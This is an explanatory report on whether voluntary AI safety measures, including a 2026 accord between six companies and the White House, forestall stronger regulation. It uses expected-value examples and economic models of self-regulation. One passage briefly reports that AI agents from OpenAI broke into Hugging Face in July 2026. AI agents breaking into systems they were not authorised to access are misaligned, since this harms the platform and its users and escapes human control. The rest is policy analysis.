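# Whether partial AI safety measures that forestall stronger regulation count as harm

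## What does it mean to forestall a stronger rule?

A partial safety measure removes some of a risk and leaves a stronger step available. It forestalls that step if it makes a binding rule less likely, later or weaker. Political scientists and economists have studied this possibility mainly in environmental policy, where firms sometimes cut pollution a little before any law requires it. Since 2023, people have raised the same worry about AI companies' safety commitments.

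On 29 September 2026 six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a one-page voluntary accord on AI safety with President Trump. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), they promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that earlier that day Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had asked the Senate to pass a binding bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, which blocked the request. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have created a safety board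 in the Commerce Department with enforceable standards, given the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and required developers to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) uses q for the status quo, p for the stronger public rule, and v for a voluntary measure whose strictness falls between the two. Suppose an industry is at q, other people want p, and the industry voluntarily moves to v. The questions are how that move affects the chance of reaching p, and whether people end up better or worse protected.

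In the September case, q is whatever the companies were doing on the 28th, v is the accord and p is Warner's bill. The fit is loose, partly because v may be very close to q. NPR noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text names no common auditor and no single testing method. A line also can't show differences in kind, and an auditor picked by the company is not obviously a weaker version of a government board with 45 days' access.

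The bigger difficulty is identifying the stronger rule, because several have been proposed. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act, under which the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk"; an AI Kill Switch Act; and a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence permanently. Each has its own chance of passing, and the same partial measure could help one and hurt another. For example, a voluntary accord on auditing might well make mandatory audits more likely while reducing support for a ban. A claim that a company "forestalled regulation" therefore needs to specify which regulation.

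Self-regulation is restraint that companies adopt without any legal requirement. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. A bill text from Senator Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model by ability, as one that shows, or that someone could modify to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The most developed kind of self-regulation among these companies is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy. A weak statute can also serve as v, at the same place on the line as a voluntary measure, and much of the argument about AI law concerns weak statutes.

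### Three complaints about a partial measure

People who dislike a partial measure tend to say one of three things about it, often in the same breath:

1. It does too little. It stops well short of p, and much of the risk remains.
2. It makes p less likely (or later, or weaker).
3. It leaves people worse off than they would have been had the industry stayed at q.

Only the last of these makes the measure worse than nothing.

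Most of the published criticism of the accord is that it does too little. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. He may be right, but the accord could still be a small improvement that has no effect on Congress.

To say that a partial measure forestalled a stronger rule is to make a causal claim, which depends on what would have happened without the measure. That is hard to establish here. On the morning of 29 September, before anyone signed the accord, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiations over a joint bill had stalled. An AFP report from before the meeting, carried in The Standard as *AI bosses head to White House as safety pressure builds*, said Congress was "all but certain" not to pass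 a comprehensive law before the November elections. Unless senators had taken the accord into account in advance, it did not cause that stall, though it could still affect what happens next.

Later events alone will not settle whether the accord forestalled a stronger rule, either. Democrats won both chambers in November, and a month later AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found several bills in circulation and no consensus on what a final law should contain. If Congress passes a strong law in 2027, the accord may still have forestalled something, since without it the law might have come sooner or gone further. Nor would a failure to pass any law show that the accord was the cause, because Congress has failed to act before when there was no accord.

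Proof that a measure forestalled a stronger rule is not enough to support the "worse off" complaint. Without v, people would start at q with some chance of moving to p, perhaps after years of waiting. With v, they lose part of that chance but get v's protection now. If p had almost no prospect of passing, they lose almost nothing. If v does nearly everything p would have done, they lose little even if p was likely.

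### How v can change the odds of p

The most familiar way a measure forestalls a stronger rule is by persuading people that someone is already dealing with the problem. In a piece for Stanford GSB (2019), one of the three professors behind the q, v, p study explains that firms signal to citizens, activist groups and politicians that they are trying to solve the problem themselves, so that spending effort on burdensome regulation looks unnecessary. In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, modest environmental programmes reduced support for strict rules among voters, activists and government officials. The accord came with such a message. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

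A partial measure can also forestall a stronger rule without changing anyone's opinion of the measure. Legislatures often act after accidents, and a partial measure that works makes accidents rarer. In AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026), Warner says of Congress, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Events in the summer of 2026 partly support him, at least on the introduction of bills. In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. WLRN connects that incident with the run of proposals that followed, and the two sponsors of a planned Stop Rogue AI Act cited it by name. It is hard to object to a measure for preventing accidents, because that is its purpose. The worrying case is a measure that prevents the small, visible accidents but leaves the large, rare one about as likely as before,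 because it removes the warnings while the main danger remains.

Legislators can also lose the incentive to act even when they know the problem remains. Passing a bill takes time, votes and favours, and if v has already delivered part of what p would deliver, the remaining gain may not be worth the fight. When seven AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023, the law firm Morrison Foerster observed in a client note, *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, that the commitments might "perhaps forestall regulation", because Congress would feel less urgency to legislate once companies were behaving well unprompted. Sometimes the effect is only to delay the stronger rule. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, presents a formal model of the contest between firms, activists and regulators in which the option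 of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays.

The remaining route is legal, where a weak law bars a stronger one outright. In the United States, a federal law can override state laws on the same matter, which lawyers call federal preemption. (Malhotra and colleagues, like economists, use "preempt" for the political effect. This report uses "forestall" to avoid confusing the two.) A federal law blocks stricter state rules if it sets a ceiling, but not if it sets a floor that states may exceed.

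One legislative project has included both a ceiling and a floor. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft package Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models, for three years unless Congress renewed the provision. This was a temporary ceiling, and it left states free to regulate how people use AI. In November, according to a Politico report relayed in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, the part of the package on catastrophic risk, so that it would override only state laws less strict than itself, which would make it a floor.

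A bill that limits how strict other laws can be may be both the stronger rule and the partial measure, depending on what it is compared with. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would place a duty of care on AI developers and also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. The draft is the stronger rule compared with no regulation, but it may be the partial measure in a state that already has, or was about to pass, a stricter law.

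A weak step can also displace a strong one without barring it, by taking its place on the agenda. In mid-September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to fast-track a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it and offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused, arguing that another study could delay action further, as Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) recounts. A study removes no risk by itself, so it barely counts as a v, but Kennedy still objected to it because he feared it would forestall stronger action.

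### The route in the other direction

A partial measure can also make p more likely by showing that p is feasible. Once several companies have worked with outside auditors for a year, it is harder to argue that nobody could carry out a mandatory audit, because there are already auditors, methods and a record of the cost. The accord allows for this, with a line that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps". Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, speaking of the same text as Sacks, told reporters that it was only "a start", Basu reports.

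The evidence that partial measures can serve as stepping stones to stronger rules is mixed. In June 2026 Trump signed an order suggesting that companies share new models with the government for a 30-day review before release. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that the companies hoped the order would strengthen their case for a federal law, and that OpenAI was proposing to make such reviews mandatory. The companies also wanted a federal law to replace a patchwork of state ones. But no mandatory review followed that autumn, and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), interprets the September accord as a White House move in the opposite direction. State laws look more promising as stepping stones. Nat Purser, whose organisation wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer, told AP in December that she was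 more hopeful about federal rules than a year before, partly because laws passed by several states had put pressure on Congress.

Several of these routes can operate at once. A voluntary audit scheme could reassure voters and give tired legislators an excuse not to act, while also training the auditors a later statute would need. Which effect is strongest is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by measure.

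### Motive is a separate question

A company can forestall a stronger rule without acting in bad faith. Some forestalling may be a show of safety put on for Congress, and Malhotra and colleagues argue that firms can use modest self-regulation as a political strategy, but none of the routes above requires this. Even if a developer writes its safety framework out of real alarm, follows it fully and would welcome a law, a senator who reads the framework may still decide that the matter can wait. The senator responds to what the company does, so the company's motives don't affect that response, at least while nobody doubts them.

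An insincere measure can fail to forestall a stronger rule. If the promises are weak enough, or the company breaks them in public, critics get a new argument for p. Motive affects how much blame a company deserves, but whether sincere or insincere, it is weak evidence about whether a stronger rule became less likely.

### Some people think p would be a mistake

So far p has stood for something worth having. Many people disagree that it is, including several who were in a position to block it. Roll Call reports that Cruz said Warner's bill gave too much authority to the safety board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for independent judges. Paul objected that the kill switch would apply too broadly, and asked whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyses drug prescriptions. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued from international competition, saying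 the day before the accord that if Congress were to "hyper-regulate", "we'll lose the race to China". The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* quotes the interview.

To someone who objects to a particular stronger rule, a measure that forestalls it benefits people, and benefits them in a second way if it also removes some of the risk. Two people can therefore agree on how the accord changed the odds of Warner's bill and still disagree about whether the accord left anyone worse off, because they disagree about the bill. The objections are also narrower than they first sound. Cruz said he was still working on his own catastrophic-risk bill with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, so he objected to Warner's bill rather than to any stronger rule at all.

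## When is a partial measure worse than none?

A partial measure leaves people worse off when the protection it adds is worth less than the chance of stronger protection it takes away. This section compares the two using illustrative numbers, not estimates for the accord or any bill.

The stronger rule would prevent S units of damage, such as dollars, injuries or deaths, and the partial measure would prevent V. The chance of getting the stronger rule is a if nobody takes the partial measure and b if somebody does. We assume the stronger rule would do everything the partial measure does, so S includes V.

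Without the measure, people can expect to avoid aS units of damage. With it, they avoid S with probability b and V the rest of the time, which comes to bS + (1 − b)V. So the measure is worse than none when

(1 − b)V < (a − b)S

A partial measure is worse than none when the good it does in cases where the stronger rule never comes is smaller than what people lose because the measure makes the stronger rule less likely.

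Suppose the stronger rule would avoid 100 units of harm (S), the partial measure would avoid 20 (V), and the stronger rule has a 30% chance of passing without the measure (a). Without the measure, people can expect to avoid 30 units. If the measure cuts the stronger rule's chance to 20%, they can expect to avoid 36, which is 6 more. If it cuts the chance to 10%, they can expect to avoid 28, which is 2 fewer. The measure breaks even at 12.5%, so it could cut the stronger rule's chance by more than half and still do some good.

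The general break-even point is b = (aS − V)/(S − V). If V is at least as large as aS, the measure can't be worse than none, even if it eliminates any chance of the stronger rule. With V = 20, this holds whenever a is 20% or less.

| Chance of the stronger rule without the measure (a) | Break-even b when V = 20 | Break-even b when V = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | never worse | 5.3% |
| 30% | 12.5% | 26.3% |
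| 60% | 50% | 57.9% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 89.5% |

The two columns differ a great deal at 30%, where a measure worth 20 units can lower the stronger rule's probability by 17 points before anyone is worse off, but a measure worth 5 units can lower it by fewer than four. If a measure does very little, even a slight drop in the chance of the stronger rule can make the measure worse than none.

### When the rule comes anyway, but later

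Suppose a stronger rule is certain to pass and a partial measure can only delay it. The rule would prevent 100 units of harm a year, and the measure prevents 20. If the rule would otherwise take effect in 2 years, the measure prevents 40 units before then. Each year of delay after that allows 80 more units of harm than the rule would have, so the measure is worse than none if it delays the rule by more than half a year. In general, if the rule would prevent S units a year and take effect in T years, and the measure prevents V units a year, the break-even delay is TV/(S − V) years. The further off the rule was, the longer the delay can be before the measure does more harm than good.

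This assumes that every year is equally dangerous, which is doubtful for AI. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, on a proposed federal provision that would override state AI laws for three years: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Suppose the danger doubles each year, and the harm that the measure and the rule would each prevent doubles too. The measure prevents 20 units of harm in the first year and 40 in the second, a gain of 60. But delaying the rule in the third year, when the danger is greater, adds harm at a rate of 320 units a year, so less than ten weeks of delay cancels the gain.

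Delay also does more harm when the damage can't be reversed. For example, Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropic funder, writes in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that if thieves took a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and the weights spread widely, people might later find ways to make that model more dangerous. A security rule passed after the theft would not recover the weights.

If the partial measure and the stronger rule prevent the same mix of damage, irreversibility increases the gain and the loss from delay in proportion, so the break-even point stays the same. If every unit of damage lasts ten years, the gain rises to 400 and the loss from each year of delay rises to 800, so half a year of delay still cancels the gain. The break-even point falls when the partial measure prevents only damage that people can recover from. The gain is then still 40, but each year of delay loses 800,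 so about eighteen days of delay cancels the gain.

### How likely was the stronger rule?

Most bills fail, so a is usually small for any one bill. State legislators introduced 1,208 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted 144, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, counted 131 enacted out of 1,134. Both counts give an enactment rate of about 12%. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed only one enacted federal law in August 2026, the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images shared without consent. If a is 12%, a measure worth 20 units could not be worse than none when the stronger rule is worth 100.

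The 12% is a crude guide because it mixes bills that hardly anyone opposed with bills that threatened large companies, and the more ambitious bills probably do worse. It also counts each failure as final, although sponsors often try again. Fiefia's own bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a Utah House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). He plans to reintroduce it.

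The chance of a stronger rule also changes with politics. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The firm sees openings for bipartisan laws, but thinks divided government leaves their scope and timing uncertain. Suppose the election raised the chance of some stronger rule from 10% to 60%. A measure worth 20 units, which could not have been worse than none in the summer, could now do net damage by lowering that chance to 45%.

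A partial measure may also make the stronger rule more likely, so that b is higher than a. If it raises the chance from 30% to 40%, the expected harm avoided rises from 30 units to 52. Early supporters of company scaling policies hoped for something like this. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and advised on such policies, predicted in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that voluntary commitments would be insufficient and described the policies as a first step. Karnofsky, who disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, expected the policies to build a wider consensus that developers should pause under certain conditions, which would make good regulation easier to get.

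Karnofsky also addressed the worry that company policies would lead governments to hold back on regulation. He argued that legislators will treat the industry's policy as a minimum if there is strong political support for going further than the companies want, and that otherwise the policy is a large gain over what people would get without it. In the first case, b stays close to a. In the second, a is so low that people have little to lose.

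The low-support half of this argument holds up well. The high-support half requires b to stay very close to a. At a = 90%, a measure worth 20 units is worse than none if b is more than 2.5 points lower. The argument also omits cases of moderate support, where perhaps a third or a half of the needed votes are in doubt and a reassuring company policy could decide whether the regulation passes. Forestalling may be most likely in those cases.

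### How much would each one prevent?

V depends on what companies do, which may be less than they promise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) points out that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action while a company changes nothing. V can also shrink over time. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), AI laboratories revise their commitments unilaterally, and when one weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. Suppose the measure in the delay example prevents 20 units in its first year and only 5 a year after that. The gain before the rule was due falls to 25 units and each year of delay loses 95, so about three months of delay cancels the gain.

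A partial measure can be worse than none. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer who builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist who adapts it for a particular use. Each can invest in safety, and they share the revenue. In their model, a weak safety standard that binds only the specialist can make the finished product less safe than it would be with no standard.

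A small example based on their formulas, with the revenue split held fixed, shows how a partial measure can be worse than none. The developer and the specialist each earn 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product, and each pays the square of the amount it adds. With no regulation, each adds half a unit, so the product has 1 unit of safety and the developer keeps 0.75 after paying 0.25. Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist to deliver a product with at least 0.9 units. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist will add all 0.9 because it still makes a small profit, earning 0.9 and paying 0.81. The developer then keeps 0.9 instead of 0.75, so it chooses to add nothing, and the rule lowers safety from 1 to 0.9.

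In Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak rule can be worse than none even if it changes no one's vote, but suitable standards on both parties avoid this. The result is theoretical and depends on safety earning revenue. When V is negative, the measure does net damage even if b equals a.

People also disagree widely about how much risk the stronger rule would remove. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Paul Christiano suggested that very good scaling policies could cut the risk from AI perhaps tenfold, or by 90%. He explained in the discussion that he had in mind international coordination to regulate development. After hearing his arguments, a commenter raised their own estimate from about a 1.15-fold reduction to about 1.25-fold, which would remove 20% of the risk. Suppose a partial measure removes 10% of the risk, and the stronger rule would have a 30% chance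 of passing without it. Using Christiano's figure, the partial measure is worse than none if it lowers that chance below about 21%. Using the commenter's figure, it is better than none even if it lowers that chance to zero.

S must also include the rule's costs, and some people will judge that these make it negative. CCIA's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the trade group's own assumptions. The figure is also not an estimate of S, because it counts savings to the Treasury and leaves out any damage the state laws would prevent. Still, anyone who concludes that a rule would do more harm than good should use a negative S. With S = −50 and V = 20, a measure that cuts the rule's chance of passing from 30%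 to 10% leaves people better off by 28 units.

### The nirvana fallacy and its opposite

V should be compared with S discounted by the chance that the stronger rule would have passed without the measure. In the example, that chance was only 30%, so the right comparison is between 20 and 30, rather than 20 and 100. The accord looks weak beside Warner's bill, and a critic who compares the two directly may wrongly conclude that it deprived people of the difference.

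The economist Harold Demsetz described this kind of mistake in *Information and Efficiency* (1969). He objected to what he called the nirvana approach, now known as the nirvana fallacy, which infers that an existing arrangement is inefficient because it falls short of an ideal. He wanted people to compare arrangements that could really exist. The mistake is easy to make, and Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, cites Demsetz's own earlier essay on property rights as a perfect example.

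In *Nirvana AI Governance*, Zhang (2025) applies Demsetz's argument to AI policy. Zhang argues that some proposals assume a government will control AI risks better than companies do, without any assessment of whether it has the expertise or can act quickly enough. Others ignore the cost of the rule, or require zero risk, which nothing in human life achieves. All of these errors inflate S. Zhang also has some confidence in market pressure, especially where users can see that a service has improved. Market pressure is less reassuring for a rare catastrophe, since users would see no difference until it happened.

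Even if a rule passes, it may differ from what its supporters wanted. Texas enacted an AI law in 2025 that began as a sweeping proposal, but legislators removed most of the duties on private companies before passing it, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A fair estimate of S would be based on the bill as the legislature was likely to amend it.

The opposite error is to compare the measure only with the present. Any measure with a positive V passes that test, because the comparison treats the chance of a stronger rule as zero. Karnofsky wrote that he would dislike fighting improvements on the status quo merely because people might mistake them for sufficient progress, but he had already argued that the political risk was low. Without that argument, a measure that improves on the status quo may not be better than what would have happened otherwise. Zhang likewise recommends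 comparing proposals with the status quo, which works only if the status quo would have lasted.

When several stronger rules are possible, each needs its own S, a and b. Suppose a voluntary audit scheme that prevents 5 units of harm raises the chance of mandatory audits, which would prevent 40, from 30% to 40%, and lowers the chance of a ban, which would prevent 100, from 5% to 2%. If at most one of the two stronger rules can pass, and either would replace the scheme, the expected harm prevented is 17 units without the scheme and 20.9 with it. A supporter of the ban could truthfully say that the scheme had more than halved the ban's chances, but people would still be better off overall.

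### Filling in the numbers

Estimating V requires comparing what companies did after adopting the measure with what they were likely to do anyway. The best guide to S is probably the record of similar binding rules elsewhere, including what they cost. Experiments can show how far a partial measure lowers support for a stronger rule, but someone would still have to work out how that loss of support affects the rule's chance of passing.

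The chances themselves are harder to estimate. Comparing them before and after a measure does not show its effect if other things changed in between. By December, Lau and colleagues report, Trahan was adding disclosure and audit requirements to the FRONTIER Act. But if a strong federal law had become more likely since the accord, the November election may explain the whole increase.

Comparing many industries or states, some with partial measures and some without, would help average out such events. But companies may adopt partial measures mainly where they expect regulation. Strong rules would then often follow partial measures, even if the measures made those rules less likely.

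Before the six companies signed the accord, someone could have asked forecasters how likely Warner's bill was to pass by the end of 2027 if the companies signed, and how likely if they refused. Both answers would have been opinions, and events can test only the first, because nobody will see what Congress would have done if the companies had refused.

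## Why would a company restrain itself to avoid regulation, and can the public gain?

Economists can use a model to compare outcomes with and without a voluntary measure. Most of the models on this question come from environmental policy. In one of them, the public is better off when companies forestall regulation, even though it would have won a stricter rule by fighting for one.

In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), the economist Thomas Lyon concludes that voluntary environmental effort pays mainly because it lets companies influence regulation. He doubts that cost savings or customers who pay more for clean products explain much of this effort. He describes a project in which an environmental group helped Dow Chemical cut toxic emissions in Midland, Michigan, by 37% while saving $5.6 million a year. The group then approached 65 other firms about similar projects, and none accepted.

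### A contest in three stages

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett show how this could work in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (1998; published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000). In their model, identical firms sell a product to a larger number of identical consumers, who dislike the firms' pollution.

1. The firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, which may be nothing. They can't reverse this choice later.
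2. The consumers see the cut and decide whether to organise. Organising has a fixed cost, because people have to learn how the pollution affects them, find out which remedies would work and agree on a strategy. If they organise, both sides lobby, and the government may require a further cut on top of the voluntary one. Each extra dollar of lobbying buys less influence than the one before.
3. The firms produce and sell, bearing the cost of the whole cut.

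When the firms choose how much to cut voluntarily, they anticipate how consumers will respond. Consumers will stay out of politics if the voluntary cut leaves them at least as well off as a political fight would, after paying for organising and lobbying. Since a fight is expensive, the firms may be able to prevent it by offering a smaller cut than consumers would win through regulation. The firms also save their own lobbying costs.

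The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose consumers can win a rule requiring a cut of 10 units if the firms do nothing. Each unit is worth 1 to consumers, lobbying costs them 2 and organising costs them 4, so campaigning for the rule leaves them with a net gain of 4. Suppose also that each unit the firms cut voluntarily reduces the mandatory cut by half a unit.

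If the firms voluntarily cut 8 units, consumers gain 8 by staying out of a fight. If consumers fight anyway, they win 6 more units but use up 6 in fighting, so they still end up with 8. A cut of 8 units is therefore just enough to keep them out. The firms prefer this cut to a fight, in which they would lose the 10 units plus what they spend on lobbying, say as much as 12 units altogether.

The table shows what happens as the cost of organising changes.

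| Consumers' cost of organising | Firms' voluntary cut | Consumers' net gain | Net gain from fighting firms that had done nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, and consumers fight | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 0, and nobody fights | 0 | 0 |

When organising costs 8, a fight isn't worth it for consumers even if the firms do nothing, so the firms do nothing. When organising costs 1, the firms would have to cut 14 units to keep consumers out, which would cost them more than a fight, so they choose to fight. Between these extremes, the easier it is for consumers to organise, the more the firms have to cut. In some versions of the model, firms can forestall a rule even when organising is free, because lobbying alone is expensive enough to deter consumers.

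### Why consumers can gain by staying out

When organising costs 4, the firms have to cut 8 units before a fight is no longer worth it for consumers. Cutting 4 would match what consumers would net from a fight if the firms had cut nothing, but it isn't enough because the cut itself makes a fight more attractive. Once the firms have cut 4 units, a fight would bring the total to 12, and consumers would net 6.

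Consumers gain if each voluntary cut reduces the mandatory cut by less than the same amount. Maxwell and colleagues prove that this happens when one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. Under the same condition, consumers who still fight for regulation spend less on lobbying after a voluntary cut, because a further cut matters less to them. A fight after a voluntary cut therefore leaves them better off than a fight without one. Consumers stay out only if that is at least as good for them as fighting after the cut, so staying out also leaves them better off than a fight without one.

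In this example, a measure that prevents 8 units of damage is better for consumers than no measure, even though it forestalls a stronger rule that would certainly have prevented 10. Consumers give up 2 units of abatement but save the 6 they would have spent campaigning for the stronger rule. The measure is worse than none under the break-even formula in the previous section because that formula leaves out campaign costs.

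Every consumer in the model pays an equal share of those costs. In practice, a few campaigners may pay most of them, while everyone benefits from cleaner air. The campaigners would then be better off when firms forestall the rule, but everyone else would lose 2 units of protection.

In the model, if a government subsidy lowered the cost of organising from 2 to 1, the firms would abandon their voluntary cut and consumers' net gain would fall from 12 to 7, before counting the subsidy. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn that paying for consumer groups to take part in politics can backfire. They also want antitrust law to let firms agree on pollution cuts. Each firm would rather leave the cutting to its competitors, so firms that can't coordinate will sometimes fail to forestall a rule they could have forestalled together.

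Consumers may gain from voluntary restraint even when it moves society further from the best outcome. In the model, political fights produce too little abatement, partly because each person counts only their own benefit when deciding how much to contribute. This problem is worse for a large group of consumers than for a small group of firms. If the best cut were 14 units and a fight would achieve 10, voluntary restraint might achieve only 8, or it might achieve 12, as in the second row of the table. Maxwell and colleagues acknowledge that restraint can raise or lower abatement, but they think it matters more whether people are better off than they would have been without it.

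### Seventeen toxic chemicals

Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the theory on American factories' releases of 17 toxic chemicals. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation required this. If the threat of regulation caused the fall, releases should have been lower in states where people could organise more easily.

They measured that threat by the number of Sierra Club and Natural Resources Defense Council members per thousand residents. Because pollution might itself affect how many people join or where they choose to live, they first predicted membership from other facts about each state, such as education and voting, and then compared predicted membership with releases. One more member per thousand residents was associated with releases per dollar of output about 5% below the average.

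Other explanations are possible. A 1986 law required companies to report their releases, and the public saw the first figures in 1989. Maxwell and colleagues cite research finding that the firms whose share prices fell most when the figures came out later cut emissions more than others in their industry. They take this as a sign that publicity made regulation more likely, but managers may just have wanted to reassure investors. There are also no figures from before 1987 to show whether releases were already falling.

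Even if the threat of regulation explains the whole decline, the data support only the claim that firms restrain themselves when they expect regulation. They don't show that people were better off than they would have been under a law limiting those 17 chemicals.

### Promises that companies can break

In the model, the voluntary cut is binding. A firm might build it into a factory, for example, or sell an environmental group the right to decide how the firm harvests timber. Maxwell and colleagues note that a cut that wasn't binding would have no strategic effect, because consumers would have no reason to rely on it.

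Most voluntary agreements with polluters are not enforceable. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, models a regulator who can punish a broken promise only by asking Congress for a law. The law arrives later, and the polluter can weaken it by lobbying. The polluter therefore keeps its promise only if

C(B) ≤ δ[C(L) + x(L)]

Here C(B) is the cost of the promised cut, C(L) is the cost of the cut the law would require, and x(L) is what the polluter would spend on lobbying. The discount factor δ, which is less than 1, is the weight the polluter gives to later costs.

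Suppose the law and the lobbying would cost the polluter 100, and δ is 0.8. The polluter will keep any agreement that costs it up to 80. It will also sign one that costs 90, then break it and face the law later, because the delay is worth 20 to it. In this model a polluter will sign any agreement, so its signature is no evidence that it will comply.

Effective lobbying weakens legislation, so an unenforceable voluntary agreement with a polluter looks better by comparison. But a weaker law is also a milder punishment for breaking the agreement, so the polluter has less reason to comply. The published version of *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (Glachant, 2007) concludes that unenforceable agreements can do better than legislation when lobbying Congress is very effective and neither the polluter nor the regulator discounts the future heavily, and it recommends using them selectively.

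### What people know, and what they can win later

Consumers in Maxwell and colleagues' model see exactly how much the firms have cut. If people overestimate the cut, the firms can keep them from organising by cutting less. In the case where organising costs 4, suppose the firms cut 3 units but everyone believes they have cut 8. Consumers don't organise and gain 3, although they would have netted 4 by organising against firms that had cut nothing.

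Restraint can also weaken consumers' position in a later fight over regulation. Suppose each unit that firms cut voluntarily reduced the mandatory cut by 1.25 units instead of 0.5, perhaps because legislators had lost interest. Firms could then keep consumers out of the fight by cutting only 3.2 units. If lobbying costs stay the same, consumers gain from restraint when each voluntary unit replaces less than one mandatory unit, and lose when it replaces more than one. In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, modest programmes reduced support for strict rules, which suggests that the second case is possible, though the experiments do not measure this ratio.

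Lyon's informal version of the argument is that the public is unlikely to lose, because activists who find the industry's efforts insufficient can still use the political resources they saved. This holds if they can resume campaigning on terms at least as good as before, but public attention often fades even if their money remains.

### Binding promises that weaken the rule

A binding promise can also do harm. In *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*, Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000) model two competing firms, one of which sells a higher-quality product, such as a cleaner one. If that firm can commit to a quality level before the regulator sets a minimum standard, the regulator sets a weaker standard, and society as a whole is worse off.

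*Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, a related working paper by Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, suggests a reason. In its model, a minimum standard leads both firms to raise their quality and lower their prices. If the leading firm has already fixed its quality, a stricter standard can't raise that quality further, so the regulator probably gains less from being strict.

Lutz and colleagues warn against long delays between passing a law that calls for new standards and issuing those standards. Senator Warner's bill would have left the job of developing enforceable standards to a safety board. If it had passed, developers could have used the time before the board acted to settle on practices that suited them.

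Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* adds boycotts to the analysis. When no regulator is active, firms restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott, and the possibility of boycotts and self-regulation helps activists and hurts firms. That possibility instead hurts activists and helps firms when a regulator is active and firms restrain themselves to forestall public rules. This is less favourable to activists than Maxwell and colleagues' result, though activists are only part of the public.

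### Restraint that brings a rule closer

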